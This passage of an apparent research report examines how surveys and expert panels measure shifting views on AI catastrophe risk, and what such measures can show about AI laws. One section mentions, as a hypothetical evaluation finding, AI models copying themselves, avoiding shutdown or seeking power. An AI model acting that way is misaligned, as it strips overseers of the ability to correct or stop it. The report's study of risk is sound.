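So the fall in the mean was probably real. It is less clear that researchers became more optimistic, because the mean probability of an extremely good outcome fell too. Grace and colleagues describe the change as a slight shift away from extreme outcomes of both kinds, which would make researchers less worried and also less hopeful.

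The clearest drop in optimism came earlier, between 2016 and 2022, when the median probability of an extremely good outcome fell from 20% to 10%. The median was still 20% in the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, which suggests that the fall came after that. Their median for an extremely bad outcome was only 2%, so the constant 5% in the table may hide a dip. However, their definition of HLMI was easier to meet, and people may expect a less capable machine to do less damage.

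Researchers also became more supportive of AI safety research, defined in the survey as work aimed mainly at reducing AI's risks rather than improving its abilities. The share who wanted society to give it more priority rose by 19 points between 2016 and 2022, far more than chance would explain. It rose another 2 points by 2023, which chance could easily explain. But respondents judged priority "relative to how much it is currently prioritized", and the current level changes. If society does more safety research each year and the share of researchers who want more stays at 70%, researchers want a higher level of it than before.

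### Which headline the figures justify

A journalist could defend three contradictory headlines about the 2023 wave, each with a single row of the table.

The surveys could support three different headlines, depending on the measure. The mean probability researchers gave to an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, which would support "AI researchers grow more optimistic". The median probability of an extremely good outcome was half its 2016 level, which could support "AI researchers grow more pessimistic", although none of that fall came in the latest year. The median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in all three surveys, which would support "AI researchers' views on risk unchanged".

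Actual reports of the survey made similar choices. VentureBeat wrote that many researchers were "increasingly concerned" by AI's rapid progress, even though the mean probability of disaster had just fallen. That would be a fair description of researchers who see earlier dates as bad news, but the survey found that researchers disagree about whether faster progress would be good. AI Impacts led its own summary with the dates, saying the expected time to human-level performance had dropped by one to five decades. This avoids describing how researchers feel, but a reader who saw only that line would not know that fewer researchers now gave high odds of catastrophe.

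An accurate summary of the change between 2022 and 2023 has to report both that AI researchers expect human-level AI sooner and that fewer of them see a high risk of disaster. It can't cover trust in regulators, because none of the results measure how well researchers expect governments to cope. The surveys are therefore less useful for judging regulation than their size suggests. Even if a law convinced every respondent that their government was competent, the results might not clearly show it.

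Comparing answers to different questions can also produce a misleading trend. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the 2023 results for a question that asked directly about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The median was again 5%, but the mean was 16.2%, compared with 9% for an extremely bad outcome. Someone who compared this 16.2% with the 14% from 2022 would report a rise in fear over a period when answers to the repeated question fell.

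### The 2023 wave and that year's policies

Between the 2022 and 2023 waves, governments discussed AI a good deal but made few binding rules for it. Anthropic's chief executive testified to the US Senate in July 2023, and California's governor ordered state agencies in September to prepare for AI. The European Union was still negotiating its AI Act. The larger events came just after the 2023 wave closed on 24 October. President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October, and the UK opened its international summit at Bletchley Park on 1 November.

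Respondents answered the survey before the executive order and the summit, so neither event can have caused the fall in the mean from 14% to 9%, unless respondents were expecting it. The sequence is easy to mistake because all three belong to the autumn of 2023, and the first paper on the survey appeared in January 2024, more than two months after the executive order.

Expectations of government action may be part of the explanation. The UK announced its summit in June 2023, and the White House said in July that it was preparing an executive order. Researchers who followed policy could already have factored much of the benefit into their outlook by October.

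The 2023 wave is therefore a baseline for both events, but it can't show their effects by itself. The baseline is fairly precise. If AI Impacts surveyed another sample of the same size, a change of about 3 percentage points in the share of respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance would be statistically significant.

AI Impacts ran another wave in 2024. Grace described the results as "coming soon", but they do not seem to have appeared. They would be valuable because 2024 was the only full year in which the executive order was in force, as President Trump revoked it in January 2025. An evaluator would still have to separate the order's effect from that of a year of new AI models.

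Respondents to the 2023 survey gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027, which is now only weeks away. Grace and colleagues reported that respondents also thought it would take 27 years for AI to have an even chance of solving, by itself, a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. AI has advanced considerably since then, so researchers would probably answer both questions differently now. The 2023 answers are still a useful baseline for measuring change, but nobody should quote them as researchers' current views.

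### What later surveys can add

Several newer studies cover AI researchers' views on risk, but none repeats the AI Impacts questions with a similar sample, so none can serve as the missing wave.

The largest survey is *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), which analysed answers from 4,260 people. It found that 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, while 9% thought the risks were greater. When asked for the "one thing" that worried them most, only 3% named an existential risk. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 11%, followed by misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs.

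O'Donovan and colleagues published their paper in March 2026 but collected the answers between 20 June and 22 July 2024. The survey closed ten days before the EU's AI Act entered into force, so it cannot be used to judge that law, just as the 2023 wave cannot be used to judge the executive order.

In 2023, 58% of AI Impacts respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, and in a survey less than a year later only 3% were most worried about existential risk. These figures don't show that fear collapsed, because the questions were different. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% and the chance of widespread fraud at 95% would count among the 58%, but might well name fraud as the bigger worry.

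The samples differ too. O'Donovan and colleagues invited almost 100,000 researchers with papers on a preprint server, including social scientists who study AI and scientists who apply it in other fields. They offered no payment. They report a response rate of 7.6%, counting everyone who started the survey. Grace gives 4%, which matches the share whose answers were included in the final analysis.

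The two teams also disagree about what such a survey should ask. O'Donovan and colleagues argue that asking for probabilities hides how varied and uncertain researchers' views are, and they point out that the AI Impacts series comes from an organisation focused on existential risk. Grace accepts that the forecasts are probably unreliable, but replies that policymakers have to guess about the future anyway, and that the guesses of many informed people are often better than the decision-maker's unstated ones. AI Impacts has the stronger design for measuring change because it has repeated its questions. But an open question like the one O'Donovan and colleagues asked could reveal something a fixed list would miss, such as a new worry.

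O'Donovan and colleagues describe another survey, of 2,352 AI scientists, in which 41% saw both high risks and high benefits in AI. If these people had to choose between "optimistic" and "pessimistic", small events could sway their answers without really changing what they expected.

Interviews can explain opinions better than surveys, but they are even harder to compare over time. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The closest question in the AI Impacts surveys was how likely it was that AI doing nearly all research would make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median answer in both 2022 and 2023 was "about even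 chance". Because that question was about likelihood rather than severity, comparing the two results does not show whether concern has grown.

The interviews are more useful for learning what researchers think of particular rules. The 25 researchers interviewed were divided over regulatory "red lines" (limits that AI developers must not cross), but almost all favoured measures that make companies more transparent. Field and colleagues also found that academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at leading AI companies, so any later survey would need a similar mix of the two groups for a fair comparison.

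*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports the most recent survey, in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development (work on the most advanced systems). In the 2023 AI Impacts wave, only 35% chose a slower rate of progress. The gap of at least 15 points may not reflect a rise in support for a slowdown, because the 2026 figure covers slowing or stopping frontier development, while the 2023 figure covers a slower rate of progress.

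That may be true, but these two figures are not enough to show it. AI Impacts asked which speed of global progress would make respondents "most optimistic for humanity's future", and the slowest option was "much slower", so respondents could not choose a halt. Someone could be content with the overall speed of AI progress and still want a pause on the most advanced systems. AI Impacts could measure how much opinion has moved by asking its 2023 question again, unchanged, of a new sample from the same six venues.

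## How expert panels moved over months and through discussion

AI Impacts draws a new sample for each wave, so its surveys can't show which researchers changed their minds. LEAP can, because the Forecasting Research Institute plans to question the same people for three years. So far, the institute seems to have reported results for only one repeated question. Other studies measured how people's estimates of AI risk changed after they discussed it for an hour, eight weeks or four months.

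### Who is on the LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute started LEAP in June 2025. By November the panel had 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 AI policy specialists. Just over half of the computer scientists are professors, and 20 of the industry members work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The policy specialists, the largest group, come from organisations such as RAND, Brookings and AI Now. Some of them may have argued for or against the laws an evaluator wants to judge.

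The institute also questions 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public, whose answers it weights to represent the US population. If the experts and both of these groups become more worried at once, the likely cause is news that everybody saw. But a new law also affects both comparison groups, so they can't show what would have happened without it.

The panel's survey waves are roughly monthly, but each has its own theme, such as robotics, security or the economy, so they don't give a monthly measure of any one outlook. About nine months passed before the organisers repeated a question.

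Not all panel members answer every survey wave. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) summarises answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. Of the roughly 400 experts and superforecasters on the panel, 264 (about two-thirds) answered both the first and eighth waves.

Losing members from one profession probably matters less than it would in other panels. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the four kinds of expert on questions about AI progress and found significant differences in 32 of 408 comparisons, where chance alone would produce about 20. But experts who agree about the speed of progress may still disagree about catastrophe.

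### The first repeated question

In the summer of 2025, LEAP's organisers asked how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040. Panellists divided 100% probability among the levels of a scale devised by the writer Nate Silver. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, level 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. A panellist's expected level is the average of the levels, weighted by the probabilities they gave.

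The organisers asked again in April and May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute reported these averages:

| | Summer 2025 | April–May 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The experts' rise is as large as if each had moved 20 percentage points of probability up one level, for example from electricity to agriculture. But individuals moved in both directions. Most (74%) stayed within one level of their first answer, while about 40 people rose by more than one level and about 29 fell by more than one. If large rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance more than a fifth of the time. The averages are better evidence of a general rise because they also count the smaller changes.

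The level that panellists thought most likely also rose. The share of matched experts who chose the technology of the century grew from 38% to 53%. Superforecasters most often chose the technology of the decade at first, and the technology of the century in 2026. They had started out more cautious than the experts, but the gap between the two groups' averages roughly halved, from 0.36 levels to 0.17.

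The scale measures how large AI's impact will be, not whether that impact is good or bad, so these results don't show that the panel became more optimistic or more pessimistic. A law that made AI safer could move the answers toward a smaller impact by preventing a disaster, or toward a larger one by making people willing to use AI more widely.

In the same wave, the organisers also asked about the timing of artificial general intelligence (AGI), and the answers could serve as a baseline. They defined AGI as AI that outperforms a top-tenth professional at 90% or more of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panellists would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the median forecast for when they would agree was 2050.

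The experts gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065, both conditional on the panel agreeing at some point. Allowing for the 20% chance that it never agrees, the overall chance reaches 50% not in 2050 but in about 2057, when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.8 × 62.5% = 50%). As in the disputed question about progress scenarios, panellists were forecasting a vote, not AGI itself.

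### A baseline for catastrophe

In LEAP's ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the organisers asked about major risks. They defined a catastrophe as the death of over a tenth of the world's population within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute published the median expert's forecasts for a catastrophe caused by AI if progress is slow and if it is rapid. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) adds the forecasts that assume neither.

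| AI catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress | No assumption about progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 0.3% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 2% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5% |

As in LEAP's first wave, AI is only a capable assistant in the slow scenario and rivals the best humans in the rapid one. In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves policymakers and society less time to adapt.

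Forecasts of catastrophe can't be scored for decades, but the Forecasting Research Institute also asked about smaller disasters, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave a 62% chance of one by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Both groups gave even odds that such a disaster, if it happens, would come by 2035. For experts, this implies about a 31% chance of one by 2035, so evaluators may learn fairly soon whether the panel is too worried about disasters of this size.

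Experts also gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Those who expected an early restriction pointed to powers under the EU's AI Act that were due to take effect in August 2026. Because experts had already allowed for a 50% chance of such a restriction, one that happens should change their forecasts of risk by only about half of its effect. However, the question covers only whether a government will act, and an expert who expects a restriction may still expect the government to act badly.

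On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension did not count as a restriction under the question's rules because Anthropic had already released the models. An evaluator who relied only on this question would miss a large government intervention.

The tenth wave ran from 16 June to 7 July and covered benefits. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 if AI progress is slow, and 500,000 if it is rapid. So experts expect rapid progress to make both catastrophe and large benefits more likely. News of a breakthrough could therefore improve their outlook on benefits while worsening it on catastrophe.

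LEAP's organisers do not seem to have repeated the catastrophe question since the ninth wave. The Forecasting Research Institute now publishes an automated alternative that combines forecasts from four leading AI models. On 10 September 2026, their median forecast for an AI catastrophe was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The institute argues that these forecasts deserve attention partly because an AI model had matched superforecasters on the institute's accuracy benchmark in July.

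The automated forecasts can show changes much sooner than an annual survey. But the institute picks the four highest-scoring models, with one from each model family, so new models will replace old ones. In September, the four models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. Replacing a single model could therefore move the median even if no model had changed its forecast. The forecasts also aren't experts' views, so they can't substitute for those views in the time before LEAP repeats its question.

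### Four months of persuasion

The Forecasting Research Institute had already tested whether discussion changes forecasts of risk. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes how 169 superforecasters and experts worked through four stages between June and October 2022. They had incentives to forecast accurately and to write explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

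The specialists began and remained more worried than the superforecasters, especially about AI. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that neither group materially changed the other's views, despite four months of discussion and incentives to share their best arguments.

One possible explanation is that the participants did not engage with each other enough. The institute tested this in April and May 2023 with a smaller group who disagreed strongly. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptical of the danger (*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*). The concerned participants were specialists recommended by the project's funder and by members of the effective altruism community. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters.

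For eight weeks, the participants read, argued online and talked on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. At the start, the concerned group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 25%, and the sceptics' was 0.10%. By the end, the medians were 20% and 0.12%.

The concerned group moved 250 times as far as the sceptics in percentage points. In log-odds, which measure how much people changed their minds, the concerned group moved 0.29 and the sceptics moved 0.18. Both groups moved slightly towards each other, but many participants said something other than the discussion had changed their forecast. Misunderstanding is unlikely to explain why the groups remained so far apart, because each could summarise the other's arguments well.

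### What would change their minds

Rosenberg and colleagues also asked the participants to look for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their view of the long-term risk. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI model had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The organisers estimated that the answer would, on average, narrow the 22.7-percentage-point gap between a typical pair from the two groups by about 1.2 points.

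If one of the most informative events of the decade would move people's risk estimates by only about a point, most laws will probably move them less. In the earlier example of a panel of 500 experts, a change had to reach 1.7 points to be statistically significant. An organiser could therefore find no change in outlook after a useful law because the survey was too small.

The two groups also wanted different evidence. The concerned participants' best cruxes were mostly about alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The sceptics' best cruxes were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. A law that paid for alignment research might therefore reassure the concerned participants without changing the sceptics' views. Publishing a test in which an AI model sought power might make the sceptics more worried, the opposite of what a regulator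 hoped for.

For both groups, another informative crux was whether their peers would change their minds. This makes a panel's average harder to interpret. If a few respected researchers announce that a law has reassured them, others may follow without learning anything new about the law, and an evaluator may count the same judgment many times.

The groups disagreed less about the distant future. Over the next thousand years, the median concerned participant gave a 40% chance of severe harm from AI, such as a collapse in population or very low wellbeing, and the median sceptic gave 30%. Both groups also thought AI would probably outperform humans at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this by 2450. They also disagreed about how well society would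 respond to the danger, which is the part of the disagreement a regulator can most affect.

One reader of the EA Forum post argued that if a long argument fails to persuade people with good forecasting records, it is probably weak. Another suggested that people who predict a break with history need longer arguments than those who expect past patterns to continue. The small change in the groups' views can't settle either claim, because sceptics would give much the same answers whether they were right or just stubborn.

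### Three rounds with 272 experts

The Delphi study in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* was less confrontational. The organisers asked experts for ratings in September 2025, then showed them the whole group's answers and anonymous explanations. The experts could revise their ratings in October and again in November. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study, lists staff of the UK and Korean AI safety institutes among the participants, so some participants were judging a policy field they worked in.

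The study's main results show the experts' final answers, but not how much those answers changed between rounds. Small changes would be weak evidence that the experts' views were firm, because the organisers filled in each expert's earlier answers in advance to save time, which made it easiest to leave them unchanged.

The study's most useful comparison for judging policy is between the experts' estimates with and without new "pragmatic" measures. Without new measures, 18 of the 24 kinds of risk had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. With them, only five did:

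| Kind of risk | Chance of catastrophe with pragmatic measures |
|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 12% |
| Environmental harm | 12% |
| Inequality and unemployment | 11% |
| Concentration of power | 11% |

Experts' estimates of the chance of catastrophe were lower with the measures in place, by 9 percentage points for weapons and cyberattacks and by 8 for misaligned AI. These figures compare the same experts' answers with and without the measures, so they don't show that the experts became more optimistic. The organisers note that the largest risks could fall by the most percentage points. Experts may therefore have lowered all the risks by a similar proportion, without thinking that policy works especially well against the largest ones.

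The risk estimates in this study are far higher than LEAP's. The average Delphi expert gave a 21.5% chance of catastrophe by 2030 from dangerous capabilities alone, if governments and organisations took no new measures. The median LEAP expert gave 0.3% for an AI catastrophe of any kind by the same year. Much of the gap comes from the definitions. The Delphi study set its threshold at a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, while LEAP set its threshold at the deaths of a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people. The Delphi participants were also risk specialists, and each rated only the risks they knew about. If an evaluator used one of these studies as a baseline and the other as a follow-up, the difference between the studies would be far larger than the effect of any law.

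### An hour at Harvard

The shortest discussion produced the largest change in estimates of catastrophe. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote about the danger of superhuman AI. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions afterward.

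Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after a public event and reported the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered both surveys. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%.

That makes the change sound larger than it was. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and the reported medians are the midpoints of those ranges, so the median jumps 20 points when the middle person's answer moves from one range to the next. The mean rose only about 6 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people chose a higher range, 6 chose a lower one and 54 did not change their answer.

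People who knew less about the subject were more likely to become worried:

| How much they had heard about AI risk | People | Went up | Went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Only two of the ten self-described experts changed their answers, so the fall in their average is very weak evidence that the event reassured experts. The results for newcomers are stronger, but the audience had chosen to attend an event with an alarming title, and people may feel pressure to agree with a warning they have just heard. Kestin and Soares surveyed people immediately after the event, so nobody knows how long the change lasted.

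Their question would also be unsuitable for judging a law, because they asked people to assume that AI companies would "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention", which excludes effective regulation. Someone who followed this instruction should give the same answer before and after a law passed, even if the law removed most of the danger.

### Comparing the movements

| Study | People | Time between first and last answers | Movement |
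|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP's repeated question | 264 matched experts and superforecasters | About nine months | Experts +0.20 levels, superforecasters +0.39 |
| Persuasion tournament | 169 | Four months | Neither side materially moved the other |
| Concerned and sceptical groups | 22 | Eight weeks | 25% to 20%, and 0.10% to 0.12% |
| Delphi study | 214 who finished | About two months | Not given in the main results |
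| Harvard event | 89 matched attendees | About an hour | Mean from 50.5% to 56.9% |

The studies used different questions, so the figures in the last column are not directly comparable. But the studies suggest that arguments have a large effect mainly on people new to them. Specialists and superforecasters who argued for months barely changed their estimates of the risk of catastrophe. So if experts' estimates change sharply after a law passes, discussion alone is unlikely to be the cause, though a change in the group's membership or unexpected AI progress could be.

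The LEAP results complicate this pattern, because the public moved less than the experts and the superforecasters. The public in LEAP had not just spent an hour listening to one argument, as the Harvard audience had. The people who follow AI most closely probably had more new information to react to over the nine months.

### How accurate the panels have been

An evaluator should give a panel's outlook more weight if its earlier forecasts were accurate. The persuasion tournament provides the best test so far, because 38 of its 172 questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* includes four results about AI:

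| What AI achieved | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Actual score on MATH, a mathematics benchmark | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Actual score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Actual score on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |

Both groups underestimated AI, superforecasters more than experts. The experts gave the Olympiad result 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplying the same ratio for all four results would favour the experts' view of AI by about 65 to 1, but only if the results were independent. They aren't, because language models improving faster than expected could account for all four.

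The superforecasters made up for these mistakes on other questions, so the two groups were about equally accurate overall. Both were too optimistic about green technology, and neither beat a simple extrapolation of current trends. The median of the participants' forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, which supports using panels instead of a few famous people, but it did not clearly beat trend extrapolation either.

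AI progress has also outpaced LEAP's forecasts. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026), a panel member, compares the panel's forecasts, including his own, with what happened. He expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. This was higher than most panellists' forecasts, but AI reached 94% by September.

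The most striking case is the Millennium Prize problems, some of the hardest open questions in mathematics. In LEAP's second wave, in August and September 2025, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one by 2040. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) recounts how Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used the company's Claude models to prove another, the Riemann hypothesis, on 20 November.

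The panel correctly put the chance above 50%, at 60% by 2040, but most experts expected a much longer wait. If the chance had been the same every year, that forecast would imply only about a 6% chance in the first year. AI researchers outside the panel did no better. Todd cites a December 2024 survey, apparently the AI Impacts wave whose results had been slow to appear, in which over 1,000 researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a problem of this kind. The 2023 wave had implied about 2050, so the researchers' forecast had, if anything, moved in the wrong direction.

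These errors weaken the claim that superforecasters' low estimates of catastrophe should carry extra weight because of their records, but they do not show that the worried experts are right. The Forecasting Research Institute found that participants' accuracy on the resolved questions was almost uncorrelated with their views on long-term risks. The most accurate forecasters included both worried and unworried people.

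Solving mathematics problems is also very different from causing harm. In October 2026, OpenAI released 372 papers of new mathematical results. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson knew of no direct practical use for any of them, though he expected that some of the ideas would eventually have one (Aaronson 2026, *The Mathocalypse*). Todd notes that most forecasters were right to expect AI to have little effect on economic growth and employment so far. They have therefore been worse at predicting what AI can do than how quickly it changes the economy, and catastrophe depends on both.

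A panel that has been surprised by AI progress should also change its view of the risk. LEAP's last known forecasts of catastrophe came before the mathematical results of the autumn. Suppose experts then gave slow progress a 30% chance, rapid progress 25% and something in between 45%, with a 4.2% risk of catastrophe by 2100 in the middle case. Using LEAP's figures for the other two cases, the overall risk would be 5%:

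0.3 × 2% + 0.45 × 4.2% + 0.25 × 10% ≈ 5%

If the autumn's results convinced them that slow progress had a 10% chance and rapid progress a 50% chance, the overall risk would rise to about 7%. A law that removed a quarter of the risk in every case would bring it back to about 5%, so the overall forecast would not show the law's effect. The forecast of risk under rapid progress would show it, falling from 10% to 7.5%.

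## How policymakers' views moved

Politicians take expert advice but decide for themselves whether to pass a law, so an evaluator may also want to know how politicians' outlook has changed. The survey of local US officials by Hatz and colleagues is useful for this because they asked the same main questions before and after the release of ChatGPT. Over the year between the two rounds, officials became more pessimistic about AI's long-run effect and more supportive of regulation, but it is harder to tell which effects they had become pessimistic about.

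### Two samples of local officials

CivicPulse, a non-profit organisation that surveys US officials for researchers, keeps a list of officials whose contact details are public. For each wave, it drew a random sample of elected officials from counties, municipalities and townships with more than 1,000 residents. Five hundred and twenty-four officials completed the survey between 1 April and 29 May 2022, and 504 between 9 May and 20 June 2023. Just under two-thirds served municipalities.

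| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's overall effect on the US until 2100 will be positive | 37% | 22% |
| AI's overall effect on the US until 2100 will be negative | 35% | 55% |
| Net balance | +2 | −33 |
| Government should regulate AI: all officials | 56% | 74% |
| Government should regulate AI: Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| Government should regulate AI: Republicans | 43% | 68% |

Hatz and colleagues did not report a statistical test of the change in answers to the long-run question. But the share expecting a negative effect rose by 20 points, and if nearly everyone answered the question, a change of more than about 6 points would be unlikely to arise by chance.

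As an experiment, the organisers varied the prompt that officials read before answering the long-run question. This had no significant effect on their answers, so the prompt is unlikely to explain such a large shift towards pessimism.

The make-up of the samples also changed, but the obvious differences would have made the shifts smaller. Republicans, who were less supportive of regulation, rose from 55% of the sample to 59%. With the 2022 mix of parties, support in 2023 would have been about 75% instead of 74%. The share of women among those who gave their gender fell from 29% to 25%. Men expected more benefits from AI than women did, so this change should have made the second sample slightly more optimistic.

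Support for regulation rose 18 points, and Republicans account for about 14 of them. They had more room to move, since three-quarters of Democrats already supported regulation in 2022. However, the difference between the two parties' shifts was not significant in Hatz and colleagues' statistical model.

An official's support for regulation is a policy preference, which is different from their outlook on AI. They might support regulation because they fear AI, or because they trust government to regulate it well. Hatz and colleagues found no significant link between officials' support for regulation and how much benefit they expected from AI, so an evaluator can't infer one from the other.

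### Why specific expectations seemed stable

The officials also rated 17 effects that AI might have between 2025 and 2050. In the two waves combined, 83% expected more surveillance in their communities and 69% expected more misinformation, but 62% expected more innovation in the US. In the main analysis, none of the 17 expectations changed significantly between 2022 and 2023. Support also did not change significantly for any of 15 specific policies, such as stricter privacy rules or a tax on companies' use of robots. Hatz and colleagues conclude that expectations "do not appear to have shifted following the launch of ChatGPT".

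This is surprising given how far the net balance fell on the long-run question. Perhaps the officials' general impression of AI got worse without any specific expectation changing much. Something similar happened among AI researchers, whose expected date for HLMI moved much further than their forecasts for particular tasks. The long-run question also covered an extra 50 years.

But the analysis was also less able to detect changes in the specific questions. Each official saw a random selection of them, such as three of the six in one group and five of the 15 about policies. About 165 people in each wave therefore rated a typical policy, and support had to change by about 11 percentage points to be statistically significant. For the expected effects, the threshold was 7 or 8 points. Hatz and colleagues also corrected for testing many results at once to limit false positives, which they acknowledge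 makes real changes easier to miss.

Hatz and colleagues filled in the missing answers using multiple imputation. For each one, a computer uses the person's other answers and characteristics to predict what they would have said, then substitutes the real answer of someone with a similar prediction. The researchers repeated this to create 120 versions of the data, because any single set of guesses would make the results look too certain.

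The description of the imputation model lists the survey questions, demographic information and survey weights, but not the year. If the model did leave out the year, a 2022 official's missing answer could have been filled in with one from 2023, or the other way round, making the two waves look more alike than they were. The problem would be worst for the policy questions, where about two-thirds of the answers were missing. It would hardly affect the two questions where views changed, on regulation and the long run, because every official was supposed to answer them.

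The model also allows each party to shift by a different amount and codes Democrats as 0, independents as 1 and Republicans as 2, so the coefficient for the year is the estimated change among Democrats. For support for regulation, it was 0.374 on a five-point scale, about half the gap between Democrats and Republicans in 2022. For the specific expectations, it was not significant, so there was no clear change among Democrats. The coefficient that tests whether the other groups changed differently was not significant either. Neither coefficient directly tests the average change among all officials, which would have been easier to detect.

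### How to count "don't know"

Officials could answer "I don't know" to many of the questions, and about a fifth did so when asked how AI would affect inequality or discrimination in their communities. In the main analysis, Hatz and colleagues counted all "I don't know" answers as neutral, or 0 on a scale from −2 to +2. In a second analysis, they treated these answers as missing and imputed values for them.

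The results changed when Hatz and colleagues used imputed answers. An index of positive impacts, which averages the officials' expectations about benefits such as jobs and innovation, fell significantly, by 0.275 between the two years. The index would fall by about that much if just over a quarter of officials moved one step down the scale on every item. Expectations about jobs, quality of life, the US economy, democracy and misinformation also changed significantly.

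Counting "don't know" as neutral can hide a change because those answers score 0 in both years. Suppose the index really fell by 0.275, and a fifth of the answers in each wave were "don't know". Counting them as neutral would reduce the measured fall to 0.22. The two figures are similar, but one might be statistically significant while the other narrowly misses. A reader told only which results were significant could wrongly think that the two analyses disagreed, with one showing growing pessimism and the other stable views.

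Coding "don't know" as neutral can also create an apparent change. Suppose officials with an opinion score AI's effect on jobs at −0.5 on average in both years, but the share who say "don't know" falls from 40% to 20% as people learn about AI. The overall average would fall from −0.3 to −0.4, even though nobody who already had an opinion became more pessimistic and those who formed one agreed with them.

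Neither method is clearly right. Imputation assumes that someone who answers "don't know" has an unstated opinion similar to those of comparable people. This is reasonable for an official who is reluctant to guess, but not for one who has never thought about AI. Coding the answer as neutral treats both officials as if they had considered the matter and expected no effect. An organiser can avoid choosing between these assumptions by publishing the share of "don't know" answers in each wave alongside the average among people who gave an opinion.

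The published paper is also inconsistent about which questions offered a "don't know" option. According to its methods section, officials had the option on questions about local effects, but not on those about wider effects or regulation. Yet Hatz and colleagues report that 26% answered "don't know" about international conflicts, 22% about the US economy and 19% about whether government should regulate AI. Anyone who repeats the survey should settle this first, since adding or removing the option could by itself change the results.

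### What ChatGPT can explain

OpenAI released ChatGPT about six months after the first survey wave and six months before the second. Hatz and colleagues note that many analysts credit the release with the surge in AI regulation, but say they "cannot rule out other simultaneous influences". They also warn that different kinds of officials may have answered in each wave. They add that six months may have been too short for officials to take in the news fully, so the survey may understate the release's effect.

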